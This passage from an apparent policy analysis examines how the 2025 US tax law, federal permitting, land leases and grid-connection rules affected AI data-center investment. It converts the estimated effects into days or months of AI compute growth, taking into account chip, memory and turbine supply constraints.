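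One of these tax breaks applies to research companies had already done, so it can't have been an incentive to do it. The law lets companies immediately deduct research costs from 2022–2024 that the old rules had made them spread over several years. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla saved $13.8 billion from this in 2025, and they could spend that cash on data centers.

The corporate minimum tax that Biden signed in 2022 limits some of these gains. It requires the largest companies to pay at least 15% of the profit they report to shareholders. Congress exempted accelerated depreciation, and the tax has mainly limited the benefit of research deductions. Bloomberg's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* reported that the minimum tax would cut Meta's gain from the 2025 law by $16 billion. Wamhoff and Gardner say a regulation the Treasury has since proposed may restore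 most of that amount.

### When extra cash leads to extra investment

For a company that can borrow easily, postponing tax is worth only the interest it saves, and the $1.60 already includes that. The extra cash matters more if lenders are reluctant or shareholders object to new debt. Both have become more likely since 2024, because the four companies' free cash flow has shrunk.

The law also postpones more tax in 2026 than in 2025, because the old bonus would have dropped to 20%. The companies pay $13.4 billion less tax in 2026 than under the old law for every $100 billion of servers they install in the United States that year. That is more than a fifth of their $62 billion of free cash flow in the year to September. Without the law, they would have had to borrow more, sell more shares or buy fewer servers. The cash effect is therefore a better explanation for part of the 2026 budgets than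 for those of 2025.

But deductions save tax only when a company has taxable profit. Amazon's current US tax was only $1.2 billion in 2025, so larger deductions could not have cut that year's bill much further. A young AI developer or data center builder that makes a loss has to carry the deduction forward to a profitable year. Full expensing therefore helps established technology companies more than it helps the newcomers that most need money.

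A separate change lets some companies deduct more interest, which could be valuable for heavily indebted projects. The deduction is capped at 30% of a company's earnings, and the new law measures those earnings before depreciation instead of after it. For a data center operator that earns $10 billion before $6 billion of depreciation, the cap rises from $1.2 billion to $3 billion. However, Brosy cites research by Richmond, Goodman and Isen, who used tax records and found that the 2017 law's limits on interest deductions had no economically significant effect on investment.

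Companies also don't have to invest the cash. The White House's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Is Igniting an American Business Boom* (2025) quotes the telecom company AT&T, which planned to build its network faster and add $1.5 billion to its pension plan. It also quotes the equipment rental company United Rentals, which raised its planned share buybacks by $400 million. The page includes estimates of Amazon's and Meta's savings, but no statement from either company that the law would lead it to build more data centers.

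### How strongly companies respond

Most economists who have studied bonus depreciation over the past two decades find that it raises investment. In *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, Zwick and Mahon (2017) used tax data from more than 120,000 firms and found that the bonus raised eligible investment relative to ineligible investment by 10.4% in 2001–2004 and by 16.9% in 2008–2010.

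These percentages would be far too high for Amazon or Microsoft in 2025. Small firms responded 95% more than large ones, and firms responded strongly only when the deduction gave them cash immediately. Chicago Booth's *Small and Cash-Poor Companies Respond More to Tax Breaks for New Equipment* explains that small businesses tend to hold little cash, so the money makes more difference to them. The corporate tax rate was also 35% then, and at 21%, moving a deduction forward is worth only three fifths as much.

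Research on the 2017 law found a similarly large response. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024) concludes that corporate investment in physical assets rose by about 11%. It also finds that accelerated depreciation produced more investment per dollar of lost revenue than some of the law's other provisions. But the 11% is for the whole law, which also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, and the 2025 law did not change that rate.

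A better way to apply this research is to start with the change in the user cost of capital, which is the yearly cost of owning an asset, including its loss of value, taxes and the return investors require. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 law lowered this cost by 2.5% for corporate equipment, compared with the 40% rule. The effect on servers is probably smaller, because most of the yearly cost of a short-lived asset is its loss of value.

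The table multiplies the 2.5% by the response that earlier studies found, then applies the results to the $416 billion that the four largest companies spent in 2025.

| Source of the response estimate | More investment for each 1% fall in user cost | Effect of the 2025 law | Effect on $416bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, low | 0.3% | 0.8% | $3bn |
| Congressional Research Service, midpoint | 0.6% | 1.5% | $6bn |
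| Congressional Research Service, high | 0.9% | 2.3% | $9bn |
| Zwick and Mahon, low | 1.5% | 3.8% | $16bn |
| Zwick and Mahon, high | 2.0% | 5.0% | $21bn |

All the dollar amounts are too high for 2025 because they count buildings and foreign sites as US equipment, include a full year's response to a law that passed in July, and are not adjusted for that year's chip shortages. The last two rows are especially doubtful for these companies because they are averages that include the much stronger response of small firms.

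The tax law could therefore account for a few billion dollars of spending in 2025. Spending rose by $165–175 billion from 2024 to 2025, which was $10–39 billion more than if 2024's growth had repeated, so the law could explain part of that extra growth but not much of the total increase.

Estimates for the whole economy are about as modest. Brosy reports the Tax Policy Center's estimate that full expensing, research deductions and the looser interest limit will together raise investment by 1.5% in 2035. The whole law would raise investment by only 1%, because higher federal debt leaves less money for private borrowers. The Congressional Research Service puts the increase in business investment at 1.3%, within a range of 0.7–2.0%.

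Supporters of the law think such estimates are too low. RealClearMarkets' *The Unsung Hero of the OBBBA* (2025) calls an increase of 2% a lower bound. Newer research by Hartley and colleagues gives this view some support, since it found a much stronger response to the 2017 law. But the Congressional Research Service argues that they misjudged how that law treated regulated power companies, which lost the right to expensing when other companies gained more of it. Even doubling the midpoint in the table would add only another $6 billion to the four companies' spending.

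No published study appears to estimate how much AI investment the 2025 law caused. The closest is *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson. It analyzes a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 to deny full expensing to AI data centers, with an exception for energy-efficient buildings. It estimates that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the US economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. Yearly revenue would fall from $6.9 billion in 2027 to below zero in 2034, as companies take the deductions they would otherwise have taken earlier.

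Their estimate may be too low. Their assumptions imply that the model starts with about $144 billion of data center equipment in 2027, of which the bill would affect $65 billion. Goldman Sachs estimated US AI investment at $581 billion in 2026. If servers make up 62% of that, they alone come to $360 billion. Doubling or tripling the results would make the revenue much larger, but the effect on the economy would still be small. The paper doesn't give a number for how many data centers companies would cancel.

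A small tax change can still decide whether a barely profitable project gets built. The Tax Foundation's hypothetical data center earns a yearly return of 9.77% without bonus depreciation and 10.56% with full expensing. A company that requires a 10% return would build it only under the new law. But a fall of about three percentage points in the operating margin would cancel the gain, and AI companies face much larger uncertainties than that about prices, demand and how long their chips will remain useful.

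It is also doubtful that many of the AI data centers of 2025 were so close to breaking even that the tax savings decided whether they were built. Cloud companies already had more orders than they could fill. American Century, which calls the law a "powerful new boost" for AI, says that spending since 2022 hadn't depended on special tax treatment.

### Permanence and the reason to buy early

The old phase-down gave companies a reason to install servers sooner. Each 20-point drop in the bonus cost a buyer about 52 cents on $100 of servers. A company that installed $10 billion of servers in January 2026 instead of December 2025 would have lost $52 million from the smaller bonus and waited another year for its deductions.

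Permanent full expensing restored the tax benefit that companies had lost as the bonus shrank. It makes servers cheaper whichever year companies buy them, so companies have a reason to buy somewhat more but less reason to buy early than under the old law. If they had been rushing to beat the phase-down, the new law would have let them slow down. A temporary extension, which the House of Representatives first passed, would have created a new deadline. Even that might have had little effect on timing, since Zwick and Mahon found little sign that earlier temporary bonuses merely led companies to invest sooner.

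Full expensing is permanent under current law, but Congress could still repeal it. In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden proposed ending it for new data centers, and Democrats won both houses in November. Trump could veto such a bill, but if companies come to expect the rules to change, they will again have a reason to install servers beforehand.

The start date also makes the law's effect harder to judge, because the law covers purchases made before it passed. A company that bought servers in March 2025 could immediately deduct 40% of the cost under the earlier law. Four months later, Congress raised the deduction to 100% for the same servers, which cut the company's tax bill after it had already bought them. Cloud companies could have gained in this way on much of the US equipment they bought that spring.

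Tax savings on purchases before July are mostly a windfall, because companies couldn't count on a new law when they bought. Earlier attempts to restore these deductions had failed, and none of the four companies cited a new law when it announced its 2025 budget. Some managers may still have bought more in the spring because they expected the law, since business groups had lobbied hard for the deductions and Republicans controlled Congress. But including these savings in a total of investment that the law "generated" would overstate its effect.

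### The chip-factory credit and OpenAI's request

The law helped chip factories much more than servers. It raised the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which dates from Biden's CHIPS Act, from 25% to 35%. The credit covers chip factories and plants that make chip-making equipment, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Because a credit reduces a company's tax directly, while a deduction only reduces its taxable profit, the increase is worth $10 on every $100 of qualifying investment. That is about six times what servers gain from full expensing compared with the 40% rule.

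The extra ten points would be worth up to $2.2 billion on a factory costing $22 billion, the average for TSMC's planned facilities in Arizona. The increase came after TSMC's March 2025 pledge, but it could have influenced the company's further $100 billion pledge in July 2026.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked the administration to work with Congress to extend the 35% credit to AI data centers, server makers and parts for the electricity grid, such as transformers. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the request in writing to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported. OpenAI argued that the extension would lower the cost of capital and attract private investment, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Urges US to Widen Chips Act Tax Credit*. Altman repeated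 the request in public on 7 November.

If the credit covered an entire $10 billion data center, it would be worth $3.5 billion, about 25 times what full expensing saves compared with the 40% rule. A subsidy that large could change which projects companies build. OpenAI's letter asked for the credit less than four months after the tax law passed, which suggests it didn't consider full expensing enough for the expansion it wanted. But any company would like a 35% subsidy, so the letter doesn't show that OpenAI would have built less without one.

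The request met opposition in Congress. One objection, made in a letter of 18 November 2025 published by the Senate Banking Committee, was that OpenAI wanted to use a credit meant for chip production to subsidize its data centers. A 35% credit on the US AI investment that Goldman Sachs estimated for 2026 would cost $203 billion, close to half of annual federal revenue from the corporate income tax.

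## Permits, federal land and electricity supply

A company that has the money for a data center can still wait years for electricity. Federal policy on permits, land and power is therefore the part of the 2025 policy turn most likely to affect the timing of investment, but it had little visible effect on opening dates by late 2026. States, utilities and equipment makers control most of the slow steps. The Energy Department has chosen developers for three of its own sites, but Biden had already ordered a similar program with earlier deadlines.

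### Who controls each step

| Step | Who mainly decides | Federal role |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Private owner | Landlord at federal sites |
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | Usually none on private land |
| Filling streams or wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers and the state | Direct |
| Air permit for generators | State agency | Sets rules under the Clean Air Act |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator and state regulator | FERC regulates interstate transmission |
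| On-site gas power | State agencies | FERC approves interstate pipelines |
| Turbines, transformers and chips | Manufacturers | Tariffs and subsidies |

States can issue permits quickly or slowly under the same federal law. Texas approved Abilene's gas plant in six days in 2024, but two years later it paused approvals of such plants for two months. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can still help by changing the rules that states apply. In September 2025 it said that builders could start work on the non-emitting parts of a site before receiving their air permit. That could save months where the air permit is the last approval outstanding.

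Federal environmental review affects fewer data centers than one would expect from the political debate about it. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to study the effects of a "major federal action" before taking it. A federal land lease, a federal loan or a large wetlands permit can count as one. A data center on private land with a state air permit and no federal money usually involves no such action, so shortening reviews wouldn't help it open sooner.

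### Biden's order and its replacement

Biden and Trump both offered federal land to data center developers and told agencies to speed up permits. The table compares Biden's order of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), with Trump's order of 23 July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

| | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
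|---|---|---|
| Eligible projects | Frontier AI data centers that win a competition for a federal site | AI data centers above 100 megawatts, and large projects for chips, turbines and grid equipment, on any land |
| Federal land | At least three sites each from the Defense and Energy departments, if possible | Sites from Defense, Energy and Interior, with no minimum |
| Timetable | Winners by 30 June 2025, permits by the end of 2025, full operation by the end of 2027 | No target for opening; agencies have 10 to 180 days for some of their own tasks |
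| Electricity | New clean power that matches the data center's use hour by hour | No clean-power condition |
| Money | Developers pay all costs, including market rent | Possible loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives |
| Environmental review | One general study, then reviews of each site that build on it | New exemptions from review; most projects with less than half federal funding presumed exempt |

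Biden's leases would also have required developers to meet security standards, let the government evaluate their models, and buy, or plan to buy, some American-made chips. Trump's order contains none of these conditions.

Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said Trump's order and the accompanying plan could become "a radical shift" in how the country develops data centers. The shift is smaller relative to Biden's order, which would already have brought federal land, faster permits and shared environmental studies. The 2025 policy turn can therefore be credited only with fewer conditions, help for projects on private land, and possible subsidies.

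The change in the electricity condition probably matters most. Biden counted gas as clean only if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. Under that rule, the 9.2 GW gas plant planned beside the Ohio campus would have needed carbon capture on a scale that no power company has built. But the rule applied only to federal sites, so a developer on private land could burn gas under either president, as Crusoe arranged to do in Abilene.

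Federal financial help is harder to credit with new projects. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion toward restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity will go to Microsoft. The loan made the restart cheaper but can't have prompted it, because the two companies had announced it in September 2024.

### What the Energy Department's sites have produced

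The department began looking for sites before Trump replaced Biden's order. In April 2025 it listed 16 possible locations and set the same goal as Biden, operation by the end of 2027. Four sites show how far the program had got by late 2026:

| Site | Plan | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW campus | SB Energy is the developer and OpenAI the main tenant; federal lease unfinished in August 2026 |
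| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW campus | Developers chosen by July 2026; federal lease unfinished in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Data center with 2 GW of on-site power | Developer chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Two plots totaling 245 acres | Department turned down all proposals for now |

Paducah has the most complete plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will build the campus and the power company NextEra will add 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The site already has transmission lines, water and fiber connections, which could save a developer years. But Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031.

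The department asked for offers in November 2025 and announced its choice on 29 July 2026, 13 months after Biden's deadline for choosing developers. The 2031 date is more than three years after Biden's target for full operation. Biden's program might not have been faster, because the dates in his order were goals, and finding enough clean power for every hour of the day could have badly delayed the sites or deterred developers altogether. But there is no sign so far that the policy turn made federal sites available sooner than Biden's program would have.

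Paducah's effect on total investment is also limited. The project's cost of more than $100 billion is about $20 billion a year if the companies spread it over five years. That is around 3% of the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs estimated for US AI investment in 2026, and Brookfield and NextEra might have spent some of the project's money on a different site.

At Savannah River, the department's nuclear security agency chose the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that companies submitted proposals for Oak Ridge by the deadline of 1 December 2025, but the department decided to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky. A spokesman said the department hadn't ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

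In Ohio, the project has spread well beyond the federal land. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that by October SB Energy had filed state applications for six data center buildings and a gas plant. In November, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reported that the company had since halved the project area in its permit application, at least partly because of concerns about cultural sites.

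SB Energy held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026 and later told Ohio it planned to start construction in October, according to Forster. But on 18 November, Pike County said construction was expected to start before the end of the year. The county's commissioners approved the proposed terms that day in a non-binding vote (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The full plan has up to 17 buildings.

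### Shorter environmental reviews

The largest cuts in review times apply to energy and mining. In April 2025 the Interior Department used Trump's energy emergency declaration to shorten reviews of projects on federal land. It set targets of about 14 days for a short environmental assessment and 28 days for a full impact statement, which normally have legal limits of one year and two years. Meeting the targets would save up to about 11 months on a short assessment and 23 months on a full statement.

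These faster reviews could help a data center only indirectly, for example if its power plant is waiting for a gas pipeline across federal land. They don't help a developer waiting for a substation on private land. The emergency procedures also exclude wind and solar projects.

The Ohio campus is already in the federal permitting program FAST-41, but a 2015 law created that program, and Biden's order also let AI projects on federal sites use it. Trump's order extends the help to private land and directs officials to move eligible projects into the program quickly. Any time FAST-41 saves in Ohio can be measured only after the agencies finish their reviews.

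### Connecting large loads to the grid

A change in the rules for grid connections could save far more time than a change in environmental review, because nearly all developers of large data centers eventually want a connection. Before granting one, the utility has to study whether its lines and power plants can meet the new demand. If they can't, the developer has to wait while the utility builds more.

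In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write a national rule for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate grid, with final action by the end of April 2026. On 18 June FERC found that the major grid operators' rules appeared inadequate for data centers and ordered the operators to fix or defend them, but it did not write a national rule. Sorg and Paullin wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) that this decision fell short of the administration's wishes but left the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

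Developers may gain most by agreeing to use less power when the grid is short. The electrical engineer Savalia argues in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* (2026) that customers who can do this will get connected faster. A grid usually runs short for only a few hours a year, so a data center that can switch to batteries or slow its computing during those hours may not have to wait for new lines. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* noted that FERC has approved one such interruptible service, for large customers of SPP, a grid operator in the central United States.

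PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio, Virginia and neighboring states, made a similar proposal to cut power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. In October 2026 FERC also rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The states' control over electricity supply to customers therefore limits what even a willing federal regulator can do.

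The grid operators submitted new proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These proposals came too late to speed up any data center that opened in 2026. Even a one-year study only identifies what the utility needs to build, and construction can take much longer.

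If the reforms work, the policy turn should get only part of the credit. FERC held a conference on data centers beside power plants in November 2024, before Trump took office, so it would probably have changed some rules anyway. Wright's request may have led FERC to act sooner and more broadly.

### Old power plants, and obstacles to new ones

The administration has also tried to keep more electricity on the grid by stopping old plants from closing. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a plant to keep running for up to 90 days in an emergency. Earlier administrations had mostly used this power during storms and heat waves. In May 2025 Wright used it to stop the planned closure of the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania, then repeatedly renewed the orders. He issued orders for more plants at the end of the year.

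Campbell and Eddystone have about 2.2 GW between them, enough for one large AI campus. Their owners would have closed them in 2025 without the orders, so the policy turn clearly preserved supply. Its effect on data centers is much less clear, because the plants help only customers that the local lines can reach, and a utility can't easily promise a new campus 15 years of power from a plant whose permission to run expires every three months. The orders also keep old and often expensive plants running, and other electricity customers share the cost.

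Meanwhile, the administration has made new wind and solar power harder to build, with measures that were not part of Biden's course:

- On 20 January 2025 Trump paused new federal approvals for wind farms. A federal court struck down the pause in December.
- In July 2025 the Interior Department began sending many routine decisions on wind and solar projects to the secretary's office for approval.
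- The 2025 tax law ends an important tax credit for wind and solar projects that started construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027.

The tax change affects the most projects because it also applies on private land. It gave developers a reason to start construction before July 2026, so they may have brought forward some solar capacity from later years to 2026 and 2027.

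Solar and batteries made up about four fifths of the generating capacity that US power companies planned to add in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration. Large batteries kept their tax credit, which is consistent with NextEra's plans for Paducah. But a policy that slows solar, the largest source of new generation, makes it harder to power data centers quickly, even if gas later fills the gap.

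### Turbines and transformers

A gas plant that gets its permit a year early may not be finished any sooner, because the developer may still have to wait for equipment. In 2025 the three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines were filling their order books for the end of the decade, and a large transformer commonly took two to three years to arrive.

Some developers avoid the wait by using smaller machines. The 620 gas engines that Texas approved for the Shackelford County site average about 4 megawatts each, whereas a large turbine can produce several hundred. Smaller engines are usually easier to get, but they burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a modern large gas plant.

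If every developer gets faster permits while turbine factories are full, the country gains little time, because the permits may change which companies receive turbines first but not how many turbines are made. Trump's July order could eventually help increase supply, because it also covers factories that make turbines, transformers and other grid equipment. But new factories take years to build, and tariffs on imported metals and electrical equipment make it harder to increase supply.

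### Growing local opposition

Residents near proposed sites object mainly to higher electricity bills, pressure on the grid, water use and pollution. Pounds reports that the two counties containing Oak Ridge have adopted two-year bans on new data centers, although the bans don't apply inside the city. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy has called for an 18-month national pause. Voters elsewhere approved dozens of limits on AI infrastructure in November 2026.

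The federal government has few direct ways to overrule a county that refuses to rezone private land. Federal land may offer a partial way around a refusal, because local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own property. A private tenant there may still have to follow some local rules and will usually need roads, water pipes and power lines that cross other people's land.

Developers and officials have instead tried to address the complaint about electricity bills. At Paducah, the new generation and batteries are supposed to exceed the campus's needs, so the surplus can go to the regional grid. In Ohio, OpenAI promised that SB Energy would pay for all the grid upgrades the campus requires. States are also setting special electricity rates for very large customers, according to Utility Dive. Such rates can discourage speculative requests for power, which might shorten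 the wait for serious projects.

### Finding the slowest step

Developers work on permits, equipment and power at the same time, so a site opens when the slowest of them is finished. Saving time anywhere else doesn't change the date. Suppose a project needs an 18-month federal review, transformers that take 30 months and a grid connection that takes 48:

| Case | Federal review (months) | Transformers (months) | Grid connection (months) | Site opens in month |
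|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 18 | 30 | 48 | 48 |
| Review cut to 1 month | 1 | 30 | 48 | 48 |
| Grid connection cut to 24 months | 18 | 30 | 24 | 30 |

The opening date does not change if the review is 17 months shorter. If the grid connection takes 24 months less, the opening comes only 18 months sooner, because getting the transformers then becomes the slowest step.

The 2025 federal turn sped up a site only if a federal action shortened the site's slowest step and Biden's policies would not have done the same. Abilene does not meet the first condition, because its power plant already had a state permit. On present evidence, the first phase in Ohio doesn't meet it either, because it will mostly use the existing grid and may stand on private land.

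The policy turn may have sped up the Paducah project. The project's slowest step is probably building 2 GW of gas generation, and the Department of Energy's offer of land with transmission lines may have shortened the search for a place to build it. The Biden administration might have offered the same land, but not for a data center that relied on ordinary gas power. If the offer did help, it saved the time the developers would have needed to find an equally good private site. The time saved would be easier to measure for a data center that opened early because it accepted interruptible power under new FERC rules. The saving there would be the number of months between the date the power arrived and the later date the utility first offered.

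## How much time a change in investment is worth

Faster permits can let a data center open sooner. A company that raises its budget also reaches a given level of spending sooner than it otherwise would. But AI investment grows so fast that a 10% increase in spending equals only about two months of ordinary growth, or about five weeks when measured in new computing power.

### Converting percentages into time

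Suppose spending grows by a factor g each year, so growth of 70% means g = 1.7. A policy then raises spending by a fraction x. Ordinary growth would have produced the same rise after T years:

- gᵀ = 1 + x
- T = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g)

Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides gives the second line. For a 10% rise at 70% growth, T is 0.0953 ÷ 0.5306 = 0.18 years, or 2.2 months. If growth is given as a doubling time, T is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1 + x). For a 10% rise, log₂(1 + x) is 0.1375.

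The table applies this to illustrative rises of 10% and 1.5%, neither of which is an estimate of the policy turn's effect on AI investment. The 10% is an upper-end figure based on the investment left unexplained if 2024's growth had continued, and it covers all causes, not just policy. The 1.5% is an economy-wide estimate for the main business provisions of the 2025 tax law, included only for scale.

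| What is growing | Rate | A 10% rise is worth | A 1.5% rise is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex | 1.7-fold a year | 66 days | 10 days |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data center | Doubles every 10 months | 42 days | 7 days |
| New AI computing capacity | Doubles every 9 months | 38 days | 6 days |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data center | Doubles every 7 months | 29 days | 5 days |

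The first row uses Epoch AI's trend for five companies since the release of GPT-4. The third uses Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's October 2026 finding, reported by Epoch AI, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The other two rows use Epoch AI's records for single sites.

A 10% rise is worth less time when measured in computing power than in dollars. Chips improve, so computing capacity grows faster than spending and takes less time to grow by 10%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year. The dollar figure shows when companies would have reached a given budget, but the computing figure is the better guide to when AI developers would have had the machines.

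The result also depends on how fast spending is growing. TrendForce expects the capex of nine American and Chinese companies to rise 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. A 10% increase in investment would be worth 48 days at the 2026 rate and 74 days at the 2027 rate. In an industry where spending grows 20% a year, it would be worth more than six months.

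Even if policy had caused the whole 38% gap between 2025 spending and Morgan Stanley's forecast, which is very unlikely, the effect would have been worth only about seven months.

### Why extra money may buy few extra chips

The computing figures assume that 10% more money buys 10% more computing power. In 2025 it probably bought less, because high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were scarce. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's supply of memory and packaging of these kinds that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. They could therefore get more processors by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but for memory and packaging they had almost no one to outbid except each other.

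Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and memory became the tighter limit. The memory shortage will probably last through 2027, so it covers most of the period in which the July 2025 tax law could have affected server orders.

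Much of the extra money has gone to memory makers. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of that came from newer chips carrying more memory rather than from higher prices. But *云厂商资本开支暴增 AI存储需求加速释放* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that the operating margin of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, had reached 80% by autumn 2026, which means it was charging far more than its memory cost to make.

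In April 2026, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of the $190 billion it then planned to spend on capex that year to higher prices for memory and other components, Tom's Hardware reported. The same equipment would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so Microsoft was paying about 15% more for it. Putting that 15% into the formula would give a gain of more than three months, even though Microsoft got no extra computing power for the money.

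Meta raised its 2026 guidance by $10 billion the same day, citing component prices and data center costs for future years (Gerut, 2026). Zuckerberg told investors that "most of that is due to higher component costs, particularly memory pricing" (24/7 Wall St., *Money Pit?*, 2026).

Worldwide demand caused these price increases, and federal policy contributed at most a small part of that demand. The increases still indicate how little an additional dollar may buy when suppliers are sold out.

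A tax deduction can help American companies outbid foreign buyers for scarce chips, but only to a limited extent. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If world supply is fixed, raising the American amount by 10% would take another 7.2% of the total, about a quarter of what all other countries combined get.

### The evidence from earlier tax incentives

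Goolsbee (1998), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10% investment tax credit raised the prices of other kinds of equipment by 3.5–7%. Much of the benefit therefore went to equipment makers and their workers instead of the companies buying the equipment. The price increase lasted several years and was largest for equipment with long order backlogs or little competition from imports.

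Goolsbee estimated a short-run supply elasticity of about 1, meaning that manufacturers supply 1% more when the price rises 1%. At that elasticity, a 10% increase in spending buys about 4.9% more equipment at prices about 4.9% higher, so the gain in computing power falls from 38 days to 19. A 1.5% increase in spending is then worth about three days. If manufacturers can't increase production at all, the gain is zero.

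Later research disputes the price effect. Karl Whelan argues in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) that Congress happened to change tax incentives at times when equipment makers' own costs were changing. After accounting for those costs, Whelan found no link between incentives and prices. In *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?* (1998), Hassett and Hubbard found that even the United States could probably buy more equipment on the world market without raising prices much.

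*Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* (House, Mocanu and Shapiro, 2017) is the most thorough reply to Goolsbee. House, Mocanu and Shapiro reproduced his result with the original data for 1962–1988, but it largely disappeared when they used revised data for 1959–2009. They also found that a subsidy worth 1% of the price raised equipment purchases by nearly 2%, and that imports supplied close to half of the increase. At that rate, full expensing, which saves $1.60 on $100 of servers, would raise purchases by about 3%, equal to 20 days of spending growth.

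For equipment in general, the later studies are more convincing than Goolsbee's, but AI servers in 2025 were different. House and colleagues left computers out of these estimates because technological progress changes computer prices so much. Prices stayed stable in the study's data in large part because foreign factories could meet the extra American demand. Imports can't help as much with AI chips, because the shortage is worldwide and the United States is already by far the largest buyer. AI servers also have long backlogs, and Goolsbee found the largest price effects where backlogs were long, so an elasticity of 1 is a reasonable assumption for 2025 and may even be too high.

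Supply can respond much more over several years. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines to get more memory. If a policy raises demand for long enough, some of the revenue from higher prices will fund new factories, which will eventually provide the additional computing power.

### From computing power to better models

More AI chips do not automatically mean more computing power for the companies with the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The supply these five don't use goes to smaller developers, other kinds of AI, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on services such as Instagram.

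A small share doesn't by itself reduce the time gained. If the world's computing power rises 10% and OpenAI and Anthropic keep the same share of it, theirs also rises 10%. The gain in time changes only if they get more or less than their usual share of the extra. Suppose the two have 20% of the total, and their computing power grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025:

| Share of the extra computing power that goes to the two developers | Rise in their own computing power | Time gained |
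|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None |
| 20%, their usual share | 10% | 25 days |
| All of it | 50% | 3.5 months |

A result between the last two rows is likely, because Anthropic and OpenAI are quickly increasing their spending on computing. Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But both developers rent most of their capacity, and Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The hyperscalers decide how much new capacity to rent out and how much to keep for their own products.

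Developers divide their computing power between training new models and serving existing ones to users. For a developer that divides it evenly, a 10% increase in total computing power would raise training capacity by 20% if all of it went to training, and would leave training capacity unchanged if all of it went to serving users. Serving users can still help later models, because the revenue pays for more chips.

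Extra capacity for serving models also gains less time than general computing figures suggest. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, 10% more capacity is worth about 23 days of growth.

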